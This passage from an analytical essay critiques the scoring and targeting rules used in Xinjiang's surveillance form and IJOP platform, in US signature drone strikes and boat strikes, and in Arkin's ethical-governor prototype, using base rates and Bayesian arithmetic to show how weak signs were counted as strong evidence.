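Taking 10 points off for every trait ranks them all equally, though it can look impartial, as if the author had declined to rank them. Residents lost 10 points for being born Uyghur and 10 for travelling to Syria, where Chinese and Syrian officials say that 1,500 Uyghurs have fought for jihadist groups. They also lost 10 for a holiday in Thailand, which was on the same list of 26 countries. Whoever wrote the form either decided that these facts were equally alarming or didn't think about it, and the effect on residents was the same.

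Nobody can later observe a person's "trustworthiness" and check the form's grade against it, so Dawes's finding that equal weights often predict well does not justify the form.

On a sheet that listed only Uyghurs, the deduction for ethnicity could not separate one resident from another, because everyone lost the same 10 points. It only moved the threshold, so that a Uyghur needed five of the other nine traits to reach the lowest grade, while a member of the Han majority would have needed six. Leaving ethnicity off the list and setting a stricter cut-off for Uyghurs would have produced the same grades, but the discrimination would then have been harder to present as one factor among ten. Residents could give up a passport or stop praying to improve their score, but they could not recover the points they lost for being Uyghur.

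Uyghurs carried out the attacks that alarmed the government in 2013 and 2014. But even if attackers are more common among Uyghurs than among Han Chinese, they can still be far too rare for ethnicity to be useful in judging an individual. In March 2019 the Chinese government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. If every one of them was guilty and Uyghur, they would make up about 0.13% of the Uyghur population, and the other 99.87% lost the same 10 points. If all 13,000 had also been among a million people in the camps, 1.3% of the detainees would have been terrorists. The real share was probably lower, since Chinese law defines terrorism so broadly that the arrests may include many people who had no part in violence.

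The ten criteria also overlap. A woman who visits her sister in Istanbul and comes home late loses 40 points for one journey: for the passport, the listed country, the late return and the foreign tie. If she is also Uyghur and of working age, she loses another 20, which leaves her with a score of 40 and makes her "unsafe" even if she has never prayed. Someone with a religious upbringing could lose 30 points for praying, knowing the faith and teaching it to their children at home. The next section describes the same double counting in decisions to launch drone strikes.

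The form also counted ethnicity indirectly through some of this overlap. Uyghurs are more likely than Han Chinese to pray daily or to have relatives in Turkey, and Izgil wrote that employers commonly discriminated against them, which would have made them more likely to be unemployed. Deleting the box for ethnicity would therefore have removed only part of ethnicity's effect on the score.

### Filling in the form

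Izgil described the procedure in New Lines' *How I Escaped China's War on Uyghurs*. On 28 June 2017 a young official phoned and gave him and his wife an hour to come to the neighbourhood office. Other people in Urumqi had been filling out the form since April. The official already had much of the family's information in a blue binder, and she filled in most of the answers herself.

When she asked about religion, Izgil said the family had none. This was false, and he believed she knew it, but she wrote his answer down without checking. When she asked about the 26 countries, he explained that the family had only passed through Istanbul on a package tour of Europe, and she replied, "It also counts."

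The two answers show how unevenly the criteria worked. People lost 10 points even for a stopover, because travel leaves a record. The deduction for praying at home, which leaves no record, fell on people who told the truth or whose neighbours reported them, while someone planning an attack would have had the strongest reason to lie.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, the answers went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines data about residents and picks out people for officials to investigate. Its other sources include cameras, checkpoints, phones and electricity meters. Police and other officials use it through a mobile app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The investigators had no password,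 so they could not see live data or the central system, but they could read many of the app's menus and instructions.

The app listed 36 types of person for special attention. Some were defined by religion, such as unofficial imams and people who had gone on pilgrimage without permission. Others were defined by everyday behavior, such as people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door or used an "abnormal" amount of electricity. One type covered households whose meter number was missing from the data officials collected on a home visit, so an official's clerical mistake could put a family under suspicion. Advisers in Vietnam, by contrast, had a code for missing answers that did not count against the hamlet.

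Human Rights Watch found from the app's code that much of the system seemed to run on conditional rules, in which one fact triggers one response. For example, if the person driving a car is not its registered owner, the rule calls for investigating the driver. The Economist reported in 2018 that the platform used machine learning, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used methods more advanced than these rules.

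Under rules of this kind, unlike the 100-point form, a single match is enough to flag someone. Suppose that each of the 35 specific types (excluding the last, "other") wrongly catches only 1% of harmless people, and that the errors are independent. Then 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30%, of harmless people would match at least one type. Real matches overlap, which lowers the figure, but some of the rules probably caught far more than 1%. The app also flagged people because of their relatives, including anyone whose relative had opened a new phone account.

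After a match, the platform instructed an official to investigate. For unusual electricity use, the official visited the household, chose an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or "no explanation", and then decided whether to refer the case to the police. At checkpoints, the app gave one of three orders for a person on its lists: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest at once.

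Apart from the religious types, most of the criteria didn't mention ethnicity or faith, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform gathered data on everyone in Xinjiang. But The Economist's reporter saw police routinely wave Han Chinese through checkpoints and always stop Uyghurs. Even a neutrally worded rule against certain phone software will mostly catch the people whose phones the police inspect. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad, and she sent him the receipt, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

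Past detention was grounds for attention, because the 36 types included anyone who had been through "political education". A mistaken detention could help justify further suspicion, much as bombing lowered a hamlet's next score. The police released one man as innocent, but a week later he set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall, and officers advised him to stay at home.

### Recorded reasons for detention

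A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, analysed in Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), shows what officials wrote down after detaining someone. It names more than 2,000 people whom the platform had apparently flagged, with detention dates from mid-2016 to late 2018. An anonymous source in Xinjiang had sent it to Radio Free Asia. To check it, Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognised 18 immediate relatives. The organisation also matched two of the identity numbers to an official blacklist and called a foreign phone number in the spreadsheet.

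The woman who answered was the sister of a detainee. The spreadsheet listed the detainee's offence as "links to sensitive countries" and recorded four calls from that number in March 2017, timed to the second.

Other entries listed reasons such as studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, travelling to another city or repeatedly switching off a phone. Officials cited one man's Quran lessons from the mid-1980s. Some entries described the person only as "untrustworthy", using the same Chinese term as the lowest grade on the form. This is good evidence that officials treated the grade as a reason for detention, though the spreadsheet does not include anyone's score.

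Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list, but did not accuse any of them of committing, planning or encouraging violence. Only a fifth of that group, or about 2% of the whole list, had supposedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had, or to someone detained on similar grounds.

A second leaked document, from Qaraqash county, contains similar criteria. In *Ideological Transformation*, Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski (2020) found that its reasons for suspicion included regular prayer, religious knowledge learned from a grandfather, and having "applied for a passport and didn't leave the country". Residents also lost points on the form for having a passport, whether or not they had used it.

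Quotas also affected who was detained. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that the authorities at first arrested people for links to militants or for spreading terrorist videos. Later, every locality had a quota, and officials began arresting drunks, people who quarrelled with neighbours and people they considered lazy, and calling them extremists. By mid-2019 the official and his colleagues were too tired to investigate properly. They asked leading questions, such as whether a man had been working in his fields, and recorded that all was well. Phoenix's district offices had faced similar quotas.

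### The government's case and the UN's findings

The Chinese government describes its policy in Xinjiang as a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism, separatism and extremism. The threat was real. In 2013 a Uyghur driver rammed pedestrians in Tiananmen Square, and in 2014 attackers with knives killed more than 30 people at a railway station in Kunming. Taipei Times (2017) quoted a propaganda official in the city of Hotan as saying "hundreds will die" without these measures. The authorities also say their technology finds criminals "with precision".

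As of 2018, the last known Uyghur attack had been in early 2017. This is the best evidence for the government's case, but it does not validate the criteria. Police who detain a large enough share of a population will probably detain some future attackers whatever rule they use, and fear may deter others. The government also controls news of violence in the region. Its claim of precision is much weaker, given what its own officials recorded in Aksu.

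The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2022), published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. It found severe restrictions on rights with a "discriminatory component", which "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity", as quoted in ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. According to *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*, the assessment also described a pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention but did not call the treatment of Uyghurs genocide. China's mission in Geneva immediately issued a long rebuttal.

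Government documents from 2018 and 2019 describe officials also using the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose "politically reliable" Uyghurs for transfer to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the state-owned company behind the platform had also built one in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for nearly $43 million. Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch could not determine how officials in Yinchuan were using their platform. These records date from 2020 or earlier, so they cannot establish which criteria the Xinjiang platform applies today.

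## American drone strikes on people identified only by behaviour

American drone crews in Pakistan and Yemen have often killed people without knowing who they were, whereas officials in Xinjiang knew the name, address and telephone number of everyone they graded. In a "signature strike", the attacker chooses targets by their behaviour or surroundings, without knowing their identities. A "personality strike" targets a specific, known person, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher whom the United States killed in Yemen in 2011.

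*Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Wittes, 2012) quotes two figures that Heller, a legal scholar, collected on the scale of signature strikes. Reuters reported in 2010 that drones had killed 500 "militants" since 2008, and that only 8% of them, about 40 people, were leaders or organisers whom the Americans could have identified beforehand. In 2011 an American official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. The official may have meant this as praise, since it suggests that crews were finding the right people without knowing their names. It doesn't show how precise the targeting rule was, because precision also depends on how many other people died for each wanted person killed.

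### Which signatures can justify an attack

The government kept its signatures secret, but about 14 had become known by the time *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013) examined whether they were lawful. A signature has no weights, so anyone who matches the description qualifies, as under the conditional rules of the police platform in Xinjiang.

According to a UCLA International Institute report (2013) on his lecture about the article, Heller asked two questions about each strike. The first was whether the law would allow an attack on a person doing what the signature describes, and the second was whether there was enough evidence that the person was doing it. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

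| Reported signature | Heller's view | Qualification or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Can be lawful | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Can be lawful | If civilians are its main users, only while it has a military use |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful | Shows age and place only |
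| "Consorting" with known militants | Never lawful | Shows contact only |
| Travelling with other armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful | Shows arms and place only |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on the meaning | Guiding fighters counts, but feeding them does not |

The lawful signatures come closest to describing something a person does for one side in a war, as the tests for direct participation in hostilities require, while the three unlawful ones describe circumstances. The fault in these three seems to lie in the first question, although the institute's report says they fail for lack of evidence. A drone crew can often be sure that a man is of military age, or that a group of men has rifles and a truck. Better cameras would not help, because a civilian can match the description perfectly.

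"Facilitating" raises a different problem because the word covers both lawful and unlawful targets. Heller thinks it could properly include gathering military intelligence in enemy territory, guiding an armed group, or supplying ammunition during fighting. It could not properly include recruitment, propaganda, financing, or giving fighters food and lodging, which sustain a war but are not part of the fighting. Two officers could apply this signature in good faith, and one might attack only people who guide fighters while the other also attacked people who cook for them.

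Heller also doubted that crews could usually gather the evidence they needed. To establish that a stranger belongs to an armed group, analysts have to follow him over time and draw on intercepted communications and informers. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who rarely justify that much work. The most controversial strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the United States had few such sources, so crews there relied most heavily on visible behaviour and were least able to check what it meant.

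He judged the signatures as outsiders described them. The actual instructions may have contained further conditions, and a crew may have needed to see several signs together. The government could have answered this part of his criticism by publishing the instructions.

### The case for striking strangers

The practice is easier to defend than it may sound, because soldiers in a conventional war hardly ever know the names of the people they shoot at. They fire at a uniform, which is also a signature, and lawyers accept this. On the American view of the law described in the first section, any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, whatever his name or rank. If crews could attack only people they had identified by name, an armed group could train and move its ordinary fighters in the open as long as it kept their names secret. Wittes noted that even Heller's article did not appear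 to reject signature strikes altogether.

A uniform identifies fighters because civilians seldom wear one. A behavioural signature can be defended on the same grounds only if few civilians match it, and in much of Yemen civilians carry rifles and ride in trucks as fighters do. Officials have sometimes defended much looser signatures. Counterterrorism officials told The New York Times in 2012 that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, "are probably up to no good". The legal test is whether a person is a fighter, and a smuggler or a fugitive may be up to no good without being one.

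In a speech in May 2013, President Obama announced that the United States would attack only terrorists who posed "a continuing and imminent threat to the American people", and only with "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. As stated, this policy ruled out firing on armed men in trucks just because they looked suspicious. But the near-certainty standard protects civilians only if the people applying it recognise them as civilians.

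### Counting the dead as enemies

Heller quoted a 2012 Times report on how the administration counted casualties in Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012). According to several officials, the administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

The description is nearly the same as the broadest signature in Heller's list. If a crew attacks men because they are of military age and in a suspect area, those same two facts are enough for the men to be recorded as combatants after they are killed.

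An invented example shows how little such a record reveals. Suppose that a series of strikes kills 400 people, of whom 320 are men of military age, and that investigators later clear 5% of the innocent men. Nobody else who died was a fighter. Let *n* be the number of dead, *m* the number of men of military age, *t* the number of those men who were fighters, and *c* the share of innocent men whom investigators clear. Then

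recorded share of combatants = (*t* + (1 − *c*)(*m* − *t*)) / *n*

| Real fighters among the 320 men | True share of fighters among the dead | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 80% | 80% |
| 160 | 40% | 78% |
| 40 | 10% | 77% |
| 0 | 0% | 76% |

When *c* is close to zero, *t* has almost no effect on the formula's result, which is close to *m*/*n*, the proportion of men of military age among the dead. Crews who killed no fighters would therefore have a record almost as good as crews who killed 320, and an official who read the figures each month could not tell whether the signatures were getting better or worse.

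Under the reported method, the count of civilian deaths therefore depends on how often someone proves a dead man innocent. An investigator has to reach the place, identify the man, and persuade the people who ordered the strike, all of which is hard in a remote district of Pakistan. The method also reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian.

The officials who described the count to the Times defended it as "simple logic". The White House later contradicted the report in standards it published in May 2013, stating that men of military age could be non-combatants and that it did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. It did not specify how much evidence was needed to classify a dead man as a combatant or a non-combatant.

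Readers of Heller's post had already raised two other objections. One pointed out that the claim had passed from unnamed officials to a reporter and might not match any real document. Heller accepted this, but replied that the government's secrecy should not protect it from criticism, and that people could take its officials at their word until it disavowed their statements. Another reader said that lawyers apply the targeting rules before a strike, whereas casualties are counted afterwards. That is a sound point about whether a particular strike was lawful, but it does not justify using the count as evidence that the strikes were accurate, as officials do when they claim low civilian casualties. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing* (2023) observed that the legal debate had barely explored whether such killing is effective.

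Heller thought the reasoning came from Vietnam, and a reader supplied an example from the memoirs of Colin Powell, who served there as an officer and later became secretary of state. If a helicopter pilot saw a peasant who looked like a suspicious "military-age male", the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. Most people move when shot at, so the first shots tended to cause the movement that the crew treated as evidence. Powell admitted that this might have been brutal, but recalled that a battalion commander he knew had died from sniper fire while watching such men from a helicopter.

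### The wedding convoy near Radda

On 12 December 2013, less than seven months after Obama's speech, 11 vehicles were taking a bride from her family's home to the groom's village near Radda, in central Yemen. Most of the 50 to 60 people in the convoy were men, and several carried assault rifles, as is customary among local tribes. The convoy had stopped on a mountain road with a flat tyre when an American drone fired four missiles at one of its pickup trucks. The attack killed 12 men and injured 15 other people.

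Radda had a reputation as an al-Qaeda stronghold, so the guests came close to matching the signature of armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls. But other signs pointed towards a wedding. The vehicles were decorated with ribbons and bows, and there were more of them than al-Qaeda's local branch normally used when it wanted to travel unnoticed. If a signature lists only signs of danger, observers have no reason to record such details, and no way to lower the threat score if they do.

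The case may not have been a pure signature strike. Officials said the target was Shawqi al-Badani, whom they blamed for a plot against an American embassy, and that he had escaped. Witnesses denied that he was there. Some told the journalist Iona Craig that another wanted militant, Nasser al-Hotami, had jumped out of the truck before the first missile hit it, but those whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had never heard of him. Baraa Shiban of the human rights group Reprieve, who interviewed survivors two days later, suspected the operators had seen men waiting in trucks and assumed they were militants. Even if officials were right about Badani, they had a name for only one man and could judge the others only by their company and surroundings.

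Two American investigations concluded that the strike had killed no civilians. According to Gregory Johnsen, a specialist on Yemen, the investigators relied almost entirely on the strike footage and on intelligence, because they could not visit the site or interview survivors. They therefore checked the decision against much the same evidence that had led to it. The CIA had told the military before the strike that it lacked confidence in the intelligence, and it believed that some civilians had probably died. The Yemeni authorities apologised, and the families received more than $1 million in compensation.

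### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The best-documented American error of this kind happened during the evacuation of Kabul. The military called the strike self-defence, but the team in charge had chosen the target by its movements. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at the airport.

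General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, gave a timeline of the strike in a briefing (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some of them conflicting. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other reports linked a compound to ISIS-K planners, and as many as six drones watched it on the morning of 29 August. A white Corolla drove up to the compound at 8:52.

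Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan and often appears in threat reports. Zemari Ahmadi, the driver of the Corolla targeted in the Kabul strike, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. The strike cell, the team in Qatar that directed the operation, followed him for eight hours.

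| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A man at the compound hands over a bag | The airport bomber had used a computer bag | It was a laptop bag, reportedly from Ahmadi's boss |
| 9:35 | The car reaches a second compound, and three men go inside | Part of a suspicious route | The aid group had an office there |
| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | At about this time, a report says an ISIS-K leader is dropping off supplies | The car had no connection with ISIS-K |
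| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's home |
| 4:11 to 4:39 | Passengers get out one by one | The car is moving closer to the airport | Ahmadi was driving colleagues home |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, and a man approaches it | A co-conspirator | The house was Ahmadi's own |

At 4:53 a drone fired one missile at the parked car. It killed Ahmadi, his sons Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), and his cousin Naser (30). CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war, lists the other five dead as Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika and Somaya (both 3), and Hayat (2).

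Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved. His published summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), found that neither the car nor its driver had posed any risk to American forces. It found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes.

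Accounts differ on what the first mistake was. McKenzie maintained that the compound did belong to ISIS-K and that militants fired rockets from or near it the next day. Just Security calls the compound misidentified. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the error was connecting it to a specific house and car. Even if McKenzie was right about the compound, a visit there was weak evidence against the visitor. Everything the strike cell concluded over the next eight hours depended on that first connection.

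### One belief counted six times

Bayes's rule, which the hamlet scores in Vietnam also used, shows how a weak suspicion can come to look like near certainty. In its shortest form,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if he is an attacker / chance of the sign if he is not)

Suppose that after the stop at the compound there was a 20% probability that the driver was an attacker, or odds of 1 to 4. The strike cell then noticed five more things: the bag, the containers, the report about supplies, the drive towards the airport, and the man in the courtyard. Suppose it treated each as three times as likely if the driver was an attacker as if he was not. These figures are invented.

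| Evidence so far | Each sign multiplies the odds by 3 | Each sign multiplies the odds by 1.2 | Each reading only repeats the first belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the compound | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Bag | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Containers | 69% | 26% | 20% |
| Report about supplies | 87% | 30% | 20% |
| Drive towards the airport | 95% | 34% | 20% |
| Man in the courtyard | 98% | 38% | 20% |

A factor of 3 might be fair if the cell had seen explosives, but it saw men loading containers. It called the containers explosives because it already suspected the driver, and it would have said the same of an innocent driver it suspected equally. A judgement it would have made either way has a factor of 1 and should leave the probability at 20%. The middle column is based on the more generous assumption that bags, containers and the rest are slightly more common among attackers than among other people,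 and even there the probability ends at 38%.

The signs were also connected because Ahmadi's job explained the bags, the passengers, and the stops at offices. Suppose that every attacker shows all five signs and that each sign appears in a quarter of innocent cars. Each sign alone then multiplies the odds that a driver is an attacker by 4. Anyone who treats the signs as independent multiplies the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 20% to 99.6%. But if the same quarter of innocent drivers show all five signs, because a normal working day with a car produces them, the five together multiply the odds only by 4, and the probability should rise only to 50%.

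Watching for longer did not correct the error. McKenzie said "this was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he blamed the lack of time to study the target's habits. Over eight hours, the cell had more to interpret and so found more apparent confirmations, but it had no independent check of the first step. Finding out what was at the second compound could have provided one.

### The defence of the strike, and what followed it

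The Intercept (2021) criticised how little it took to condemn Ahmadi, pointing to the laptop bag and the common car. Said considered the cell's reading reasonable given what it knew. The Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike* quotes him asking people to imagine that the threat had been real and nobody had acted: "We might be investigating them today".

The threshold formula from the first section shows both the force and the danger of this argument. The attack on 26 August killed at least 183 people, and the strike killed ten. If every death counts equally and another attack would have been as deadly, the formula favours firing whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 10/(10 + 183), or about 5%. The cell believed that the courtyard was clear of civilians, so its own estimate would have put the threshold even lower. But the cell was tracking several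 vehicles that day, and the same arithmetic might have justified destroying all of them. Haque's requirement of at least a reasonable belief would rule that out. Commanders also had other ways to reduce the danger, and had already closed the airport gates.

The cell made a separate error about bystanders. When Said studied the video carefully, he found signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch, though he acknowledged that he was not under the pressure the cell had faced. The support teams who operated the drones had only a secure chat for passing on what they noticed. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias and better ways to share information and check for civilians. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

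The same belief shaped how officials interpreted the results of the strike. The missile caused a larger fire than they expected, which they took for a second explosion. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, told reporters that the apparent second explosion made it reasonable to conclude that the car had contained explosives. McKenzie's investigators later decided that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

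The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 partly redacted pages that Central Command released after The New York Times requested them. Six of nine witnesses said they learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one of them about 20 minutes later. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead. Central Command said that day that civilian casualties were possible but that it had no indications of any. On 1 September, Milley called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator.

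McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times identified Ahmadi. The command had opened its own investigation within a day of the strike, so it might have discovered the mistake without the newspaper. But three of the dead were men of military age, and if the strike had happened where no reporter could go, the counting method described in 2012 could have left them in the records as enemies. The full report of Said's investigation is classified, as is a later study, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022).

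### Strikes on boats since September 2025

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* put the death toll at at least 246 people by 1 December 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US Forces Strike Kills Six Alleged Narco-Terrorists in Caribbean Sea* (2026), published the same day, gave an official total of at least 235 dead in 70 attacks.

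The most recent of those attacks, on 30 November 2026, killed six people. US Southern Command said that the vessel was a fast boat on a known smuggling route, and that "confirmed intelligence" showed its involvement in trafficking. It called the dead "narco-terrorists" but did not name them or say whether there were drugs aboard. The stated criteria all concern the boat and its route, and the people are labelled because they were aboard. After a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the individuals aboard before attacking. On that account, a hired deckhand or a passenger is as open to attack as a smuggler.

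The larger dispute is whether the law of war applies. President Trump says the United States is in an "armed conflict" with Latin American drug cartels, and his administration calls the strikes lawful self-defence. In an armed conflict, American forces may attack members of an enemy armed group without first trying to arrest them. Otherwise, much stricter human rights law applies, under which killing a suspect is broadly a last resort to protect life. Some Democratic lawmakers and military law scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. Dan Kovalik, a lawyer for fishermen who are suing the government, said that officials who suspect someone of trafficking "need to go get a warrant for their arrest", according to Truthout's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike, Alleged Subsequent Torture*.

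Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that he found the attacks unlawful and thought they could plausibly amount to crimes against humanity.

Heller argued in 2013 that a state's right of self-defence is not enough to justify killing a particular person, because the killing must also be lawful under either the law of war or human rights law. He concluded that human rights law would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. Even if the law of war applies, the administration has a difficulty, because by his reasoning people who merely finance an armed group are not lawful targets, and carrying cocaine to raise money for a cartel looks much more like financing than like moving weapons. Curley (2026) reports in *Survivors Sue Trump Admin. Over 'Illegal' Boat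 Strikes* that the fishermen make a similar claim in their lawsuit, that the strikes would be war crimes even in an armed conflict.

Outsiders cannot assess the government's full justification for the boat strikes because its legal opinion is secret. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered the administration to give him the document by 14 October so he could decide whether to release it. ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026), a statement from one of the organisations suing for the opinion, quotes his finding that the Pentagon had treated it as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes.

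The first attack, in September 2025, also involved behaviour that could be interpreted in two ways. Two men survived it and were trying to climb back onto the boat when American forces struck again, a source told CBS News. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress argued that the men might still have been in the fight, but anyone left in the open sea would try to climb onto whatever was still afloat.

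A navy or coast guard crew that stops a boat can search it, question the people aboard, and discover that its suspicion was wrong, whereas a missile destroys most of the evidence that could show a mistake. In one disputed case, unusually, an inspection preceded the alleged strike. IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* reports that Ecuadorian naval personnel searched a fishing boat on 17 March 2026 and found nothing illicit, although the crew did not match the departure list. Hours later, the fishermen say, two armed drones from an American-operated ship hit the boat and set it on fire, badly burning two men. The whole crew survived. The American military and Coast Guard have denied involvement in incidents with Ecuadorian fishing boats, and Human Rights Watch could not establish who launched the drones.

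## Ronald Arkin's ethical governor: the laws of war written as program conditions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the laws of war into a program to check each attack before an armed robot carried it out. The program had a list of legal conditions and blocked any attack that failed even one of them. Arkin called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them from running too fast. He was working on it while American drone crews in Pakistan were attacking unidentified people based on descriptions of suspicious behaviour.

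The governor was a research prototype. Arkin described the design in a 2007 technical report. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes the report's conclusion that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated a working version in a simulator, with an imaginary drone. *Communications of the ACM* reported that the US Army had funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, and that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

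### How the program decided

One program flew the simulated drone and proposed attacks. The governor sat between that program and the weapons. It evaluated an attack only if someone had authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The drone's sensors then had to identify the target as an enemy with a certainty, *c*, at least as high as a threshold, *τ*, fixed before the mission.

After that, the governor checked two lists of rules. The prohibitions, *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on, included a ban on attacking targets near cultural landmarks. If even one prohibition applied, the governor blocked the attack. The obligations, *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, included an order to engage enemy convoys, and at least one of them had to apply. Finally, the governor estimated the harm the attack would do, *H*, and compared it with a limit, *L*, that rose with the target's military value, *v*. In symbols,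 it allowed an attack only if

(*c* ≥ *τ*) and not (*F*₁ or *F*₂ or …) and (*O*₁ or *O*₂ or …) and (*H* ≤ *L*(*v*))

The prohibitions came from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The obligations came only from the rules of engagement, since the law permits attacks on fighters but does not order them. Requiring an obligation before the drone can fire is a sensible precaution, because the drone then holds its fire in any situation that no instruction covers. But this protects people less when the obligation is worded broadly, as in an order to engage enemy convoys.

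### The funeral

Arkin based one of the test scenarios on a real event. In July 2006 an American drone photographed a group in southern Afghanistan that NBC News described as 190 Taliban fighters standing in rows. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military considered bombing them. After watching for some time, it concluded that they were in a cemetery and were probably burying insurgents killed nearby earlier that day. NBC reported that the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. In its statement, the military gave no reason for holding back, but said that coalition forces held themselves to a higher moral standard than their enemies.

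In the simulation, the drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The flight program proposed an attack. The governor determined that the target was near a cultural landmark, a category that included cemeteries. It blocked the attack and reported which prohibition had applied.

The people watching in 2006 had worked out from the pictures that the place was a cemetery and that a funeral was probably under way. This was much harder than the program's task, because its map already included the cemetery's position. None of the prohibitions described for the test mentioned funerals, so the rule about landmarks would not have protected the mourners if they had stood in an open field. The program also received the label "enemy" for the whole group, although relatives who take no part in the fighting go to funerals too.

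| What the program received | What it worked out |
|---|---|
| That the target was an enemy group or convoy, and how certain this was | Whether the certainty reached the threshold |
| The positions of the cemetery, a hospital and an apartment building | Whether the target or the blast came too close to them |
| The prohibitions and obligations | Which of them applied |
| The target's military value, and the harm allowed at each value | Whether the estimated harm was within the limit |
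| The effects of each weapon | Which weapon to use, and from where |

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledged that they were making a major assumption in supposing that sensors could tell fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle and measure their own uncertainty. The assumption is reasonable for testing the logic, but it sets aside the task at which the Kabul strike cell failed. If the cell had used a governor in August 2021, its members would have entered an attacker, a car full of explosives and a courtyard clear of civilians, and the program would probably have approved the strike.

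Missing information is also a problem, because a prohibition applies only when the program has a fact that triggers it. If the map omits a clinic, the governor presumably proceeds as though there were no clinic. Patriot's crews had similarly treated a missing reply as stronger evidence than it was.

### A veto and a points total

Like Guiora's checklist, the governor lets a single answer stop an attack, which a points total cannot guarantee. Suppose a rule gives 1 point for every ten enemy fighters in a group, subtracts 10 points if the group is in a cemetery, and orders an attack at 5 points or more. Sixty fighters in a cemetery would score 6 − 10 = −4, so the rule would not order an attack. The 190 men in the photograph would score 19 − 10 = 9, so it would. The governor's prohibition applies regardless of the number of fighters.

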